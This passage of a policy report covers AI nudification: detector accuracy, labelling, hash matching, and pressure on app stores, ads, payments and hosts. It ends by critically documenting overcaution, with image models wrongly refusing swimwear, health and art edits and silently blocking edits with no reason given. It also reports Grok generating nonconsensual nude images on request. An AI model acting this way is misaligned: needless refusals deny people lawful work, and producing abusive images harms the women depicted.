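Forensic detectors look for traces that AI leaves by accident, which vary with the kind of edit. According to *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025), inpainting with a mask often leaves a patch whose fine noise doesn't match the rest of the photo. Tools that redraw the whole picture, as many chat-based ones do, may instead leave a faint signature throughout it.

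Detectors often do very well on images taken straight from a generator. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, tested them on images that had circulated online. They collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images from news sites, fact-checkers and social media posts, and a person checked the evidence for each one, such as the creator's admission or the unedited original. They added 638 real photographs of similar subjects, then ran 24 detectors on all of them. Ten were conventional image detectors, six were vision-language models specialised in spotting fakes, and eight were general-purpose models such as Gemini.

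Yu and colleagues scored each detector by its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to AI images and photographs:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of AI images caught} + \text{share of photographs accepted}}{2}$$

The table compares results on three sets of images, where guessing would score 50%. Synthbuster contains clean pictures from diffusion models. ITW-SM contains real and AI images from major social networks and comes from *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and Karageorgiou, 2025).

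| Detector | Synthbuster (laboratory) | ITW-SM (social media) | WildAIGC-Bench (documented fakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 99.8% | 91.3% | 60.6% |
| B-Free | 97.0% | 89.7% | 66.6% |
| DDA | 92.1% | 87.2% | 64.6% |
| OmniAID | 91.6% | 95.7% | 62.5% |
| UniGenDet | 83.3% | 85.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not given | Not given | 79.2% |

PE-518, which Yu and colleagues trained, went from nearly perfect to not much better than guessing. It still accepted 98.3% of the photographs but caught only 22.8% of the AI images. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best score of the 24 but missed 40% of the AI images.

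The benchmark covers news events, adverts and similar subjects, so the figures for nudified pictures could be better or worse. One good reason to expect the general-purpose models to do worse is that part of their advantage came from context, and a nudified photo of a private person rarely comes with a news story or a helpful caption. Kimi K3, for example, correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the basis that the sign had survived the wildfire. For 126 of the AI images, Yu and colleagues compared the original post with a version cropped to the picture itself. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 61.9% of the full posts but only 34.1% of the cropped pictures.

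New generators cause some of the errors. On EvalGEN, a set of images from newer kinds of generator, the ten conventional detectors caught between 51% and almost 100%. The best detectors seem to perform well, but EvalGEN contains no real photographs, so a detector that labelled every image as AI-generated would get a perfect score. *REALIS* (2026) measured how often a detector rates a random AI image as more likely to be AI-generated than a random photograph, with 0.5 equal to chance. The average was 0.867 on its validation images. On its "Expert" set, it was 0.754 for open-source generators and 0.744 for proprietary ones.

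Sharing a picture damages it further. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) introduced RRDataset, which includes pictures that had been shared several times on social networks. In Yu and colleagues' tests, B-Free scored 71.9% on RRDataset and 97.0% on Synthbuster. The two sets also show different subjects, so compression may not explain the whole drop. Better design can recover some of the loss. Konstantinidou and colleagues report that their changes improved several detectors by an average of 26.87% on social media images, measured by the same kind of ranking measure as in *REALIS*.

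Detectors do worst when only part of a photo has changed, as in nudification by inpainting. Yu and colleagues had the unedited originals for 20 of their AI edits, and for 17 of those pairs, most detectors accepted both versions as real. Bilgiç (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested detectors on 30,000 sets of matched images. Commercial tools scored over 90% on ordinary inpainted photos but about 55% when the AI's traces were confined to the edited region. DDA's score fell from 97.6% to 58.4%. These detectors had mostly been reacting to faint traces elsewhere in the picture and had learned little about the part that AI made.

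If an employer runs a nudified picture through a detector and the detector wrongly labels it genuine, the woman in it is worse off than if nobody had checked. Schools, employers and police should never treat a negative result as evidence that a nude picture is real. Platforms don't need a detector to decide whether to remove a nude picture shared without consent, because sharing it is abusive whether the body is real or invented.

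### Does it help to label the picture as fake?

Critics of labelling argue that it would repair little of the harm even if detection worked perfectly and every nudified picture carried a clear label, and the evidence mostly supports them.

The Grok pictures are close to a natural test of labelling. They appeared directly below the requests that produced them, so anyone who saw one in its thread could tell that it was fake. That is a better label than most platforms would add. Women still objected, including the one who told Grok that she hadn't given it permission, and abusers still seemed to find the pictures worth making.

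The interviews with victims that Fontana and colleagues cite suggest that labelling a picture as fake may not prevent the isolation victims described, though they are only indirect evidence because they didn't test labels. That isolation doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. Someone can withdraw from her friends because they have all seen a sexual picture of her, even if they know the body is invented. A label also does nothing about the person who made the picture, who may be in her class or office.

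A label does help when the harm depends on people believing the picture. The user who wanted a teacher to lose her job needed the school to think the picture was real, or at least to be unsure. A blackmailer also loses some leverage if the victim can prove the picture is fake. In those cases the victim needs something she can show to a particular person, such as a written finding from the company whose tool made the picture.

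Platforms should take a nudified picture down and give the victim whatever they know about its origin. A public label on a picture that stays online is much less useful, and could make things worse if a platform treats it as an alternative to removal.

### Matching copies of a picture someone has reported

Once someone has reported a picture, a platform can look for copies by comparing fingerprints, or hashes, without working out how the picture was made.

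A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash is designed to change very little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. A simple version divides a picture into squares, measures how bright each one is, and writes 1 for a square that is brighter than the picture's average and 0 for one that isn't. The distance between two fingerprints $a$ and $b$ is the number of positions where they differ:

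$$D(a,b) = \sum_i |a_i - b_i|$$

Here is an example with eight squares and made-up brightness values from 0 to 255.

| Picture | Brightness of each square | Average | Fingerprint | Distance from the reported picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported picture | 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 115, 50, 125 | 120 | 11001001 | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 198, 182, 63, 44, 187, 124, 52, 128 | 122.25 | 11001101 | 1 |
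| New picture of the same person | 90, 170, 150, 60, 180, 40, 160, 70 | 115 | 01101010 | 4 |

Compression made the sixth square slightly brighter than average, so one bit changed. A platform that allows a distance of 1 would find the copy. The new picture differs in half of its bits, which is about normal for two unrelated pictures. Allowing a greater distance finds copies that have been altered more heavily, but also flags more innocent pictures. Real systems use longer fingerprints, which makes accidental matches much rarer.

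### How StopNCII works

StopNCII is a free service for adults who want to stop an intimate picture from spreading. The Revenge Porn Helpline, part of the British charity SWGfL, runs it. As *How StopNCII.org Works* explains, the person selects the picture on their own phone or computer, where software calculates the fingerprint, and only the fingerprint leaves the device. Participating companies look for matches on their services and remove those that break their own rules on intimate images. The person gets a case number and a PIN to check progress or withdraw the case.

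This means victims no longer have to send an intimate picture to a stranger to get help with it. It also means the companies can't see what they are matching until they find a copy, so they check each match against their rules.

By November 2025, people had used StopNCII to protect 2 million images in over 785,000 cases, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). The number of images had grown 97% in a year. These figures count what people submitted and don't measure how many copies were found or removed. The most recent participants to join were the social network Bluesky, F2F.com and SafetyKit, and Google had announced in September 2025 that it would join.

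Videos are a weak point for hash matching. *Google Partners with StopNCII.org to Combat Non-Consensual Imagery* (2025) reports that StopNCII uses a perceptual hash called PDQ for pictures but MD5 for videos. If so, a recompressed video no longer matches the original. About a third of the synthetic NCII that Cui and colleagues collected on 4chan was video.

StopNCII doesn't accept pictures of anyone under 18. In the UK, young people can use Report Remove, where analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assess the picture and the helpline Childline supports the child. The analysts confirmed 221 reports involving suspected fakes as CSAM in 2025 and 268 by the end of June 2026, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have been made without AI. The IWF also runs a matching service for smaller platforms, which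 had checked more than 12.5 million files and found over 16,000 matches by the end of 2025, according to IWF's *How We Work With Companies*.

### Why a new picture has no match

Matching works only for pictures that somebody has already reported, as Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* points out. This limits it more for nudified pictures than for real ones. A real intimate photo is a single image, and the person in it often has a copy, but an abuser who repeats a nudification request gets a different picture each time, possibly within seconds.

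The victim may not have any of the images. *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, the service's home page, requires that the person still have the picture and that it show them nude, semi-nude or in a sexual act. Someone who has only heard that a picture is circulating in a group chat can't submit a fingerprint of it, and an ordinary clothed photo of her doesn't qualify.

Accepting the clothed photo would not be a simple fix. If the body takes up a small part of the frame, the nudified version might have nearly the same fingerprint as the original, so a platform that blocked one would also block the other. If the body fills the frame, the two fingerprints would probably differ too much to match. A platform could use a near match as a reason to check for nudity, but this would mean keeping fingerprints of millions of people's everyday photos.

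Collecting fingerprints from companies as well as victims would be more practical. A social network that removes a nudified picture has the file and can fingerprint it immediately, even if the woman in it has never seen it. xAI could have done the same for the abusive pictures that Grok made. SWGfL has called for platforms to share fingerprints through StopNCII's system, and nudification makes the case for this much stronger. But one mistaken entry could block a lawful picture on every participating site, so a person should review each picture before its fingerprint goes on the shared list. Anyone whose picture is blocked should also be able to appeal.

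## App stores, search engines, advertising, payments and web hosts

Fingerprint matching removes copies of a picture that already exists, but cutting a nudification service off from its customers could stop some pictures from being made at all. The companies that provide its web address and servers, send it visitors and process its payments can each refuse to serve it.

| Business | What it can see | What it can cut off |
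|---|---|---|
| App store | The developer's account, the listing and whatever the app shows a reviewer | Downloads, updates and in-app payments |
| Search engine | The text and links on public pages | Links in its results |
| Social network or advertising firm | The ad or post, the account behind it and where its link leads | Ads, accounts and links |
| Payment firm | The merchant's account, the amounts and customers' complaints | Payments through its system |
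| Web host or delivery network | The site's traffic and often its pages | Its own service, until the site moves |
| Domain registrar or registry | The web address and the registration details | The address itself |

Except for some web hosts, these businesses can't see the photos that customers upload, so they have to judge the whole service rather than individual edits.

### Where the visitors come from

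The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) used estimates from the web analytics firm SimilarWeb to work out how people reached the ten busiest nudification sites, which had 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026. "Direct" visitors mostly typed the address or used a bookmark. The last column is a rough estimate of how much traffic might ultimately depend on each route.

| Route | Visits | Share of visits | Share if direct visitors first came by a link |
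|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% | – |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% | 53% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% | 34% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% | 8% |
| Display ads | 4.4 million | 2.7% | 6% |

If every search engine dropped nudification sites, the sites would immediately lose at most a quarter of their visits. Removing all ads and social media links to them would reduce visits by about 6%. Neither step would affect people who visit directly, because they already have the address.

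But direct visitors learned the address somewhere. If they all first arrived through a link, in the same proportions as the people who use links now, search would account for 53% of all visits (25.0 of every 47.5 that come through a link). Delisting could then eventually halve the traffic as old customers stopped visiting. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because some people hear about a site from a friend, and about two thirds of the 29 apps in the study that Tech Policy Press describes gave discounts or credits for recruiting others. People who lose one link may also click on another.

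SimilarWeb's figures are modelled estimates, and these leave out phone apps and Telegram bots. They understate the importance of advertising because many ads lead to an app instead of a website.

### Apps that hide what they do

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American watchdog group, identified 55 apps in Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress women in photos. According to ISD's summary, the apps had more than 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million. That is about 17 cents per download, so most people probably never paid, and many may have wanted the app for something else.

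Both stores removed most of the apps that TTP found. In March, ISD still found numerous nudification apps in both stores by searching for common marketing terms, but the same searches returned nothing in June. The stores had evidently acted against apps that openly advertised undressing. ISD warns that face-swapping, clothes-changing and general editing apps can do the same thing under a harmless description.

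Later investigations suggest that many such apps stayed in the stores. In a November letter to Meta, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited a September TTP investigation that found 332 ads on Facebook and Instagram containing apparent CSAM. Of these, 298 led to AI image and video apps in Apple's or Google's store.

The letter also describes research by AI Forensics into a network of 444 connected apps. Some hid their sexual features from people who opened the app directly but showed them to people who arrived through a Facebook or Instagram ad. A reviewer who opens such an app from the store could see an ordinary photo editor, so reviewers should also open apps through their ads. They should check apps again after approval too, because developers can use their own servers to change what an app displays. Meta knows which ads lead to which apps, so it could send the stores a list.

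### Search results and gateway pages

ISD found links to nudification tools on the first page of results from Google, Bing and Yahoo. Many were in articles ranking the "best" tools, and some of these articles were on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. ISD also asked six AI chatbots for a list of such tools. All six refused, including those from Google and Microsoft, whose search engines had returned the links.

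Search engines have a harder job, because they must also show news reports and advice for victims. But a page that ranks undressing tools and links to each one is fairly easy to tell apart from a news report, and removing such pages from search results would also reduce the traffic the tools get from other websites. The people who publish these pages often have a financial motive. One nudification site claims to have paid $2.6 million in commissions, at up to 40% of revenue. If that's true, its promoters brought in at least $6.5 million.

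"Gateway pages" are a more targeted kind of promotion. Each shows a named person's biography and ordinary photos next to a link to a nudification app, so a visitor has both the tool and the material for an abusive picture. Because the page may contain no sexual image, a rule requiring sites to remove NCII may not cover it.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how many members of the European Parliament such pages affect. The audit, for the German think tank Agora Digital, ran from 26 to 30 September 2026. The researchers searched for the names of all 720 members on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or intrusive photos of women. They used ten custom Google search engines, each covering 20 sites, and sorted the valid results without downloading any sexual material.

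They found 50 affected members. Of these, 46 were women, roughly one in six of the women in the Parliament. One member can appear in several rows of this table.

| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image that was still online | 8 |
| A gateway page | 22 |
| Another live result about the member, such as a forum request | 11 |
| A search result whose content the researchers could no longer find | 37 |
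| A search result from a site that authorities had seized | 26 |

"Affected" is a broad term here. Eight members, all women, appeared in a sexual image that was still online, and some of the old results may come from pages that never contained such an image. But the audit couldn't detect images in private chats or on pages Google hadn't indexed.

An earlier audit, *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), gives some evidence that these results aren't just noise. It found 147 affected members, 138 of them women, among the 5,872 in the EU's national parliaments. Shultz also ran the same kind of search on 100 invented names and got results for only seven, all of which happened to match real adult performers, so these sites don't produce a page for any name. The seven matches also show why someone has to check whom each result refers to before counting it. *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel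 sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026) reports that 119 members of the European Parliament pressed for stricter measures after the audit.

Both audits found that search results remain after the sites they link to are taken down. One site that authorities seized in June 2026 still appeared nearly four months later in Google's results for the names of ten members of the European Parliament. The links no longer lead to a picture, but an employer or voter who searches for the woman's name still sees it connected with pornography.

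Shultz and colleagues want search engines to automatically remove every result from a website once authorities have seized it. This is the easiest of their proposals to support, because an authority has already acted against the site and Google wouldn't have to make its own judgment. They also want the EU's ban on nudification apps to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models. Under their proposals, app stores, payment providers, hosts and registrars would have to check for abuse of their services, and could be liable for failing to prevent it. Regulators would act on their own initiative instead of waiting for victims to complain.

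### Advertising on social networks

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, prohibits ads for nudification apps. In June 2025 it sued the Hong Kong company behind one network of these apps to stop the company from advertising on Meta's platforms. Meta announced the lawsuit in *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025).

Indicator had followed this advertiser for more than a year and reports that it kept coming back, using dozens of web addresses and hundreds of advertising accounts to place thousands of ads. Nudification ads often contain no full nudity, or only a few nude frames in a longer video, so filters for sexual content tend to miss them. Meta said it had built a classifier to recognise the ads without relying on nudity. While writing about the lawsuit, Indicator still found 13 active ads for the same network and more than 100 for other nudification services. Meta removed the ads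 Indicator reported.

Meta also shares the addresses of these services with other technology companies through a programme called Lantern. It has shared more than 3,800 since March 2025, according to CBS News' *Meta files lawsuit against maker of "nudify" app technology*. ISD later found 181 websites, so many of the 3,800 were probably spare or short-lived addresses for the same services. Sharing them makes sense because removing the apps from one platform "isn't enough", as Meta said in a statement quoted in AdNews' *Meta fights ‘nudify’ apps*.

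The ads continued, and ISD found one that had run more than 600 times in the UK between April and July 2025. Free Press Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Host 7,600 Ads For China App* (2026) describes a TTP report on ads that came through a Chinese advertising partner of Meta. By September, Mantzarlis had counted at least 11,000 ads, many from repeat offenders who were easy to detect (*Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, 2026). AI Forensics linked the network of 444 apps it studied to more than 84,000 ads since the start of the year.

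These counts don't show that the problem grew, because each group searched for different things. Some of the 84,000 ads may also have promoted an app's harmless features, and nobody outside Meta knows how many ads it blocked. Meta's clearest failure was not stopping repeat offenders, since it had the information to recognise them. It should verify who is paying before it accepts ads for apps that edit photos of people, and ban the payer as well as the ad.

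YouTube accounted for 1.82 million visits to the ten busiest nudification websites and X for 1.3 million, compared with 855,000 for Facebook and Instagram combined. On X, 3,674 accounts posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times in about five months. X could have stopped all of those links by blocking the tool's web address, but it still allowed links to all ten sites when ISD published its findings.

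On 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta for information about nudification apps. It wants to know whether they properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they do to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps (*EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). The Commission had already asked both app stores about these apps in October 2025. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, but the answers could show what the stores knew and when. The Commission didn't send the new requests to payment firms, web hosts or registrars, whose decisions can also affect people who go directly to nudification sites.

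### Payments

A payment firm can cut off an operator's income without knowing anything about a particular picture. Pressure from payment firms helped change the model-sharing site Civitai. But Civitai had other business to protect, while many nudification sites have undressing people as their main product.

ISD found the names or logos of payment companies on many of the 181 sites, including Square on 39, PayPal on 20 and Visa on 19, though this doesn't prove that the companies work with the sites. ISD followed the payment process on 28 sites and found that some "pay by card" buttons led to a cryptocurrency intermediary. The customer sees an ordinary checkout, but the card company may see only a purchase from the intermediary. To stop these payments, card companies would have to hold the intermediaries responsible for the businesses they serve.

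Some operators avoid card companies altogether. ISD's automated survey found references to cryptocurrency on 24 sites, and probably missed others. One site with over a million visitors a month also recruited people to accept payments through their personal accounts on payment apps. At least four of the 28 sites took Telegram Stars, a currency people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple and Google prohibit nudification apps, but they can't necessarily see what someone later buys with Stars. Telegram can see this, and it hosts many of the bots that accept Stars, so it is the obvious company to refuse the payments.

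Even a complete payment ban wouldn't prevent every nudified image, because 26 of the 29 apps offered a free trial or free tier, according to Tech Policy Press. A ban works gradually, by making it harder for operators to pay for computing and promotion.

### Web hosts and lawsuits

Cutting off a site's hosting or web address affects everyone who uses it, including the 52.5% who arrive directly. The sites also share a few suppliers. ISD found that 104 of the 181 sites used Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects sites from attack, and 65 had registered their address through Namecheap. ISD stresses that it is not suggesting these companies know about their role.

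A site that loses its host can move to another and keep its address, so its customers may hardly notice. Losing the address does more damage, because bookmarks and old links stop working. Operators prepare for this by running several sites at once. Among the 28 sites it examined closely, ISD found at least 12 groups of web addresses that appeared to share an operator. Registrars should therefore look for a customer's other addresses before they suspend one, or visitors will move to the next.

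San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, has combined this kind of pressure with lawsuits. In August 2024 he sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited nudification websites. His office traced some of the operators through search and payment companies, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. By June 2025, ten sites were offline or inaccessible in California, and some registrars and registries had helped, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). One company agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again. The payment equals the income from about 156,000 images at the average price of $0.64 per image that Gibson and colleagues found.

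Progress then slowed. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, reports that by February two defendants had settled and 11 sites were down, "at least in California". The city was still trying to serve papers on one defendant. Operators also make themselves hard to sue. One of the busiest sites is registered as a company in both England and Belize, while its terms of service specify Estonian law.

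The lawsuit doesn't seem to have shrunk the market. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024), the sued sites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month. The ten busiest sites in ISD's study averaged about 54 million a month in the winter of 2025–26. The two figures come from different sources, and publicity about Grok may have raised the later one. Traffic might also have grown faster without the lawsuit.

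### Do users give up or go elsewhere?

Closing a service can deter its users or just displace them to another one. If a site with a million monthly visitors closes and 700,000 of them find a replacement, the number of people using such sites falls by only 300,000. The authorities could truthfully announce that they closed a site with a million visitors, but that figure would overstate the drop in use.

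Plenty of evidence suggests that enforcement pushes this activity elsewhere. ISD reports that new Telegram bots quickly replace those Telegram removes, and that some bots tell users in advance where to go. Shultz believes that deepfake makers moved to less visible places after authorities seized several large public collections. He cites research showing that daily activity on a 4chan board for requests nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, before the board closed in May. Better video models and the attention around Grok could also explain some of that growth.

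Displacement can leave victims worse off, because someone who moves from a website to a forum may have to share the victim's photo and name with strangers. But fewer people will take that step. Measures in app stores and on social networks mostly affect casual users, such as teenagers who tap on an ad out of curiosity. These users are much easier to deter than regular customers with cryptocurrency accounts.

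Closing one route at a time probably moves most regular users to another route, while closing several together should deter more people. Nobody seems to have measured this. Researchers could track the combined traffic of a fixed list of services, including apps and Telegram bots, for several months before and after a large removal. They should count operators as well as websites, since an operator can replace a closed site with a copy.

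### When a private company gets it wrong

The companies with the most power over nudification services also have power over lawful services of other kinds. A card company can refuse every adult business to avoid trouble, including sites where performers consented to everything. An app store can remove a clothes-changing app that a fashion shop uses. Blocking every site on ISD's list would also stop some harmless editing, because the list includes general-purpose image editors.

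Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, warns that the EU ban's large fines will encourage companies to block too much, and that governments could later use the same controls against other content. Liability for hosts and payment firms would create a similar incentive, because they lose little by wrongly dropping a small customer but could face a penalty for keeping an abusive one. Experts also expect court action to face free-speech challenges under the US Constitution, according to Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025).

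The more of a business a company's decision would cut off, the stronger the evidence it should need. A social network can reject a suspicious ad and reconsider the next day with little harm to an honest advertiser. A registrar that suspends a web address takes down the whole business, so it should have a court order or plain proof, such as a home page that offers to undress "any woman". A general image editor with weak safeguards should get a warning and a deadline to fix them before it is cut off, unless it is producing CSAM. Any business that loses its payments, app listing or web address should get the reason in writing and be able to appeal to a person who didn't make the original decision.

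## What the safeguards cost lawful editing

Every safeguard also blocks some harmless edits. This mostly affects people whose pictures involve bare skin, such as swimwear sellers, shoppers trying on clothes, doctors, breastfeeding advisers, artists, satirists, adult performers and people editing photos of themselves. Nobody has measured well how often it happens to any of these groups. Clothes sellers have documented the most refusals, and there is hardly any record of refusals for some of the other groups.

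### Swimwear, underwear and virtual try-on

In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a seller of lingerie and sleepwear complains that Google's image model keeps refusing ordinary product pictures, and asks for the settings in use before 20 January. A swimwear designer says the filter even flagged a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. In an earlier thread, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, apparently started by the same seller, a developer was building a virtual try-on feature, which shows shoppers wearing clothes they might buy, and found that it worked for office wear and hiking clothes but often failed for sleepwear and beachwear. Another user guessed that the Grok scandal had frightened Google.

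People who post on such forums usually have a grievance, and readers can't see the pictures they tried to make. But a company that sells try-on software has admitted to the same problem. In FASHN AI's *[App & API] Improved Safety System to Reduce False Positives* (2025), it said it had retrained its filter after customers reported mistakes, and warned that some false alarms would remain for children's clothes, lingerie and swimwear.

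Virtual try-on is the hardest lawful use to protect, because a shopper who wants to see herself in a bikini asks for the same edit that Grok users made to photos of strangers. Only proof that she is the person in the photo would distinguish her request from theirs.

Wrongful refusals can also drive users to companies with weaker safeguards. One forum user recommended moving to Alibaba's Qwen because it accepts swimwear, but Qwen's hosted editor also allowed nearly all the harmful requests in tests by Yang and colleagues.

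### Health, art and adult work

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured wrongful refusals by text-to-image systems. They used a language model to write harmless prompts that sound risky, kept the ones that another model tended to refuse, and produced a harmful version of each. The table shows the results for sexual content, with about 200 harmless and 200 harmful prompts for most systems.

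| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| OpenAI's DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100% |
| OpenAI's DALL-E 3, through the API | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a safety checker | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause them, and all these systems are now old. The differences between systems are more useful than the refusal rates themselves. Across systems and subjects, safer systems tended to refuse more harmless prompts (rank correlation 0.898). But Imagen 3 caught only about three more harmful prompts than DALL-E 3's API, while wrongly refusing 68 more harmless ones. A very strict operator could therefore probably allow many more lawful pictures while letting through only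 slightly more abuse.

Rewording a refused prompt is a poor remedy. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite the harmless sexual-content prompts, FLUX1.1 Pro still refused 41.9% of them, and only 66.2% of the rewrites kept the original meaning.

Safeguards have blocked health education images in a few documented cases, mostly because of crude word filters. A writer for The Intercept (2023) asked two image generators for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse. DALL-E 2 refused, and Midjourney returned a message that the word "abortion" was banned. In the same article, which Radio Free (2023) reposted, a woman says Midjourney banned her prompt for a fun picture of a placenta, which she wanted as a gift for a cell biologist. Current systems process whole sentences and probably make fewer of these mistakes, but developers don't seem to publish tests on health pictures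 that would confirm this.

Some classifiers misclassify artists' figure studies as pornography, in some cases more often when the figure is female. Newsrooms may need to blur an explicit picture before publishing it, but Gemini and GPT Image sometimes refused this kind of request in Yang and colleagues' tests.

Most refusals of adult performers' lawful edits are deliberate. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba all prohibit sexual content, according to Yang and colleagues' survey of their policies, so a performer who wants to retouch her own explicit photos with their tools breaks their rules even though the edit is lawful. A company that counts only refusals of permitted requests as mistakes would leave this refusal out of its error rate.

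Applying one rule to everybody makes these conflicts worse. Song and colleagues wrote separate nudity policies for lingerie shops, medical reference, art galleries, dating apps and family settings, among others. An operator could do the same for business customers whose work it has verified, giving a hospital the medical policy, for example, while keeping a general policy for the public.

### When abuse is rare, most blocks are mistakes

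Even an accurate check blocks mostly lawful edits if few of the edits it examines are abusive. Let $\pi$ be the share of edits that are abusive, $c$ the share of abusive edits that the check catches and $f$ the share of lawful edits that it wrongly blocks. The share of blocks that are right is

$$\frac{c\pi}{c\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

A hypothetical editor receives 10 million edit requests. Its check catches 95% of the abusive ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The rows differ only in the share of requests that are abusive.

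| Abusive share of edits | Abusive edits blocked | Lawful edits blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 3% | 285,000 | 97,000 | 74.6% |
| 50% | 4,750,000 | 50,000 | 99.0% |

Even in the 0.1% row, the check may be worth running, since it stops nearly all the abuse and lets 99% of lawful edits through. But a block is then weak evidence against the person who made the request, so the operator shouldn't close an account or call the police because of one.

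The 3% row is close to the share of confirmed cases that Fontana and colleagues found on Grok's public account. The share on an ordinary photo editor is probably much lower, though operators don't publish it.

An operator can't change how many of its users are abusive, but it can choose which edits go through the strict check. If it exempts every edit that leaves a real person's clothing and body unchanged, abuse will make up a much larger share of the edits it checks. The exempted edits will face almost no risk of a wrongful block, and a larger share of blocks will be correct.

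### Adding a second check

Suppose the editor in the 0.1% row adds another check with the same error rates. The operator can block an edit when either check objects, or only when both do. If the checks make their mistakes independently, these rules stop the following shares of edits:

$$\text{either: } 1-0.05^2 = 99.75\% \text{ of abusive edits}, \quad 1-0.99^2 = 1.99\% \text{ of lawful edits}$$

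$$\text{both: } 0.95^2 = 90.25\% \text{ of abusive edits}, \quad 0.01^2 = 0.01\% \text{ of lawful edits}$$

Blocking an edit when either check flags it stops 475 more abusive edits than one check alone, but it also blocks about 98,900 more lawful ones, or roughly 208 for each extra abusive edit stopped. Blocking only when both checks flag an edit looks far better, because it stops 9,025 abusive edits and only 999 lawful ones.

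That last figure is too good to expect in practice, because different checks tend to wrongly block the same pictures. Google and OpenAI built their systems separately, but in Yang and colleagues' tests both wrongly blocked pictures with themes close to the forbidden ones far more often than everyday photos. GPT Image, for example, wrongly blocked 11.5% of the pictures with close themes and 0.7% of the everyday photos. If two checks both react to bare skin, a beach photo that wrongly triggers one is likely to trigger the other.

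Suppose that 2% of lawful edits show swimwear or something similar, and that each check wrongly blocks half of these but no other lawful edits. Each check then still wrongly blocks 1% of lawful edits overall. Suppose also that 10% of abusive edits are hard to recognise, and that each check misses half of these and catches all the others. Within each of these two groups, the checks make mistakes independently.

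| Rule | Abusive edits blocked | Lawful edits blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| Either objects, independent errors | 9,975 | 198,801 | 4.8% |
| Both object, independent errors | 9,025 | 999 | 90.0% |
| Either objects, shared difficult cases | 9,750 | 149,850 | 6.1% |
| Both object, shared difficult cases | 9,250 | 49,950 | 15.6% |

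When both checks find the same cases difficult, blocking an edit only if both object still stops 50 times as many lawful edits as a calculation that assumes independent errors predicts. The average also hides large differences between users. In this example, a single check blocks half of a swimwear shop's edits. The share rises to three quarters if either check can block an edit and falls to a quarter if both must object, while someone who edits pictures of coats and sofas has none blocked.

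Operators should combine checks that use different evidence, because a text classifier and a before-and-after comparison will probably share fewer mistakes than two nudity detectors. Operators should also report wrongful blocks by type of picture, because the editor could be useless to one trade even if the overall rate is only 1%.

### Refusals, missing abilities and collected data

A wrongful refusal is the easiest of these problems to fix. Magnific's *AI generation guidelines* let users contest a flagged image for free. Pixelcut acknowledges in its *AI Generation Policy & Suspensions* that safe prompts sometimes trigger its filter, and says it usually restores access to its AI tools automatically after 24 hours. The wait is short for a hobbyist, but a freelancer could miss a deadline because of it.

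People can appeal a blocked edit only if they know what happened. In *Zero-Tolerance Policy on Photos Causes Silent Failure and Customer Churn*, a paying user complains that Gemini blocked changes to uploaded photos without an error message or a reason. In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, another subscriber describes a filter that accepted a smiling woman on a white background but refused one holding a notebook. Given no explanation, the subscriber tried shorter prompts and a private browser window. Most shoppers won't appeal over one blocked swimsuit edit, so a small number of appeals doesn't show that the filter makes few mistakes.

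When a developer removes an ability from the model itself, an appeal can't restore it. A surgeon with a patient's signed consent gets the same poorly rendered anatomy as everyone else and has to find another model.

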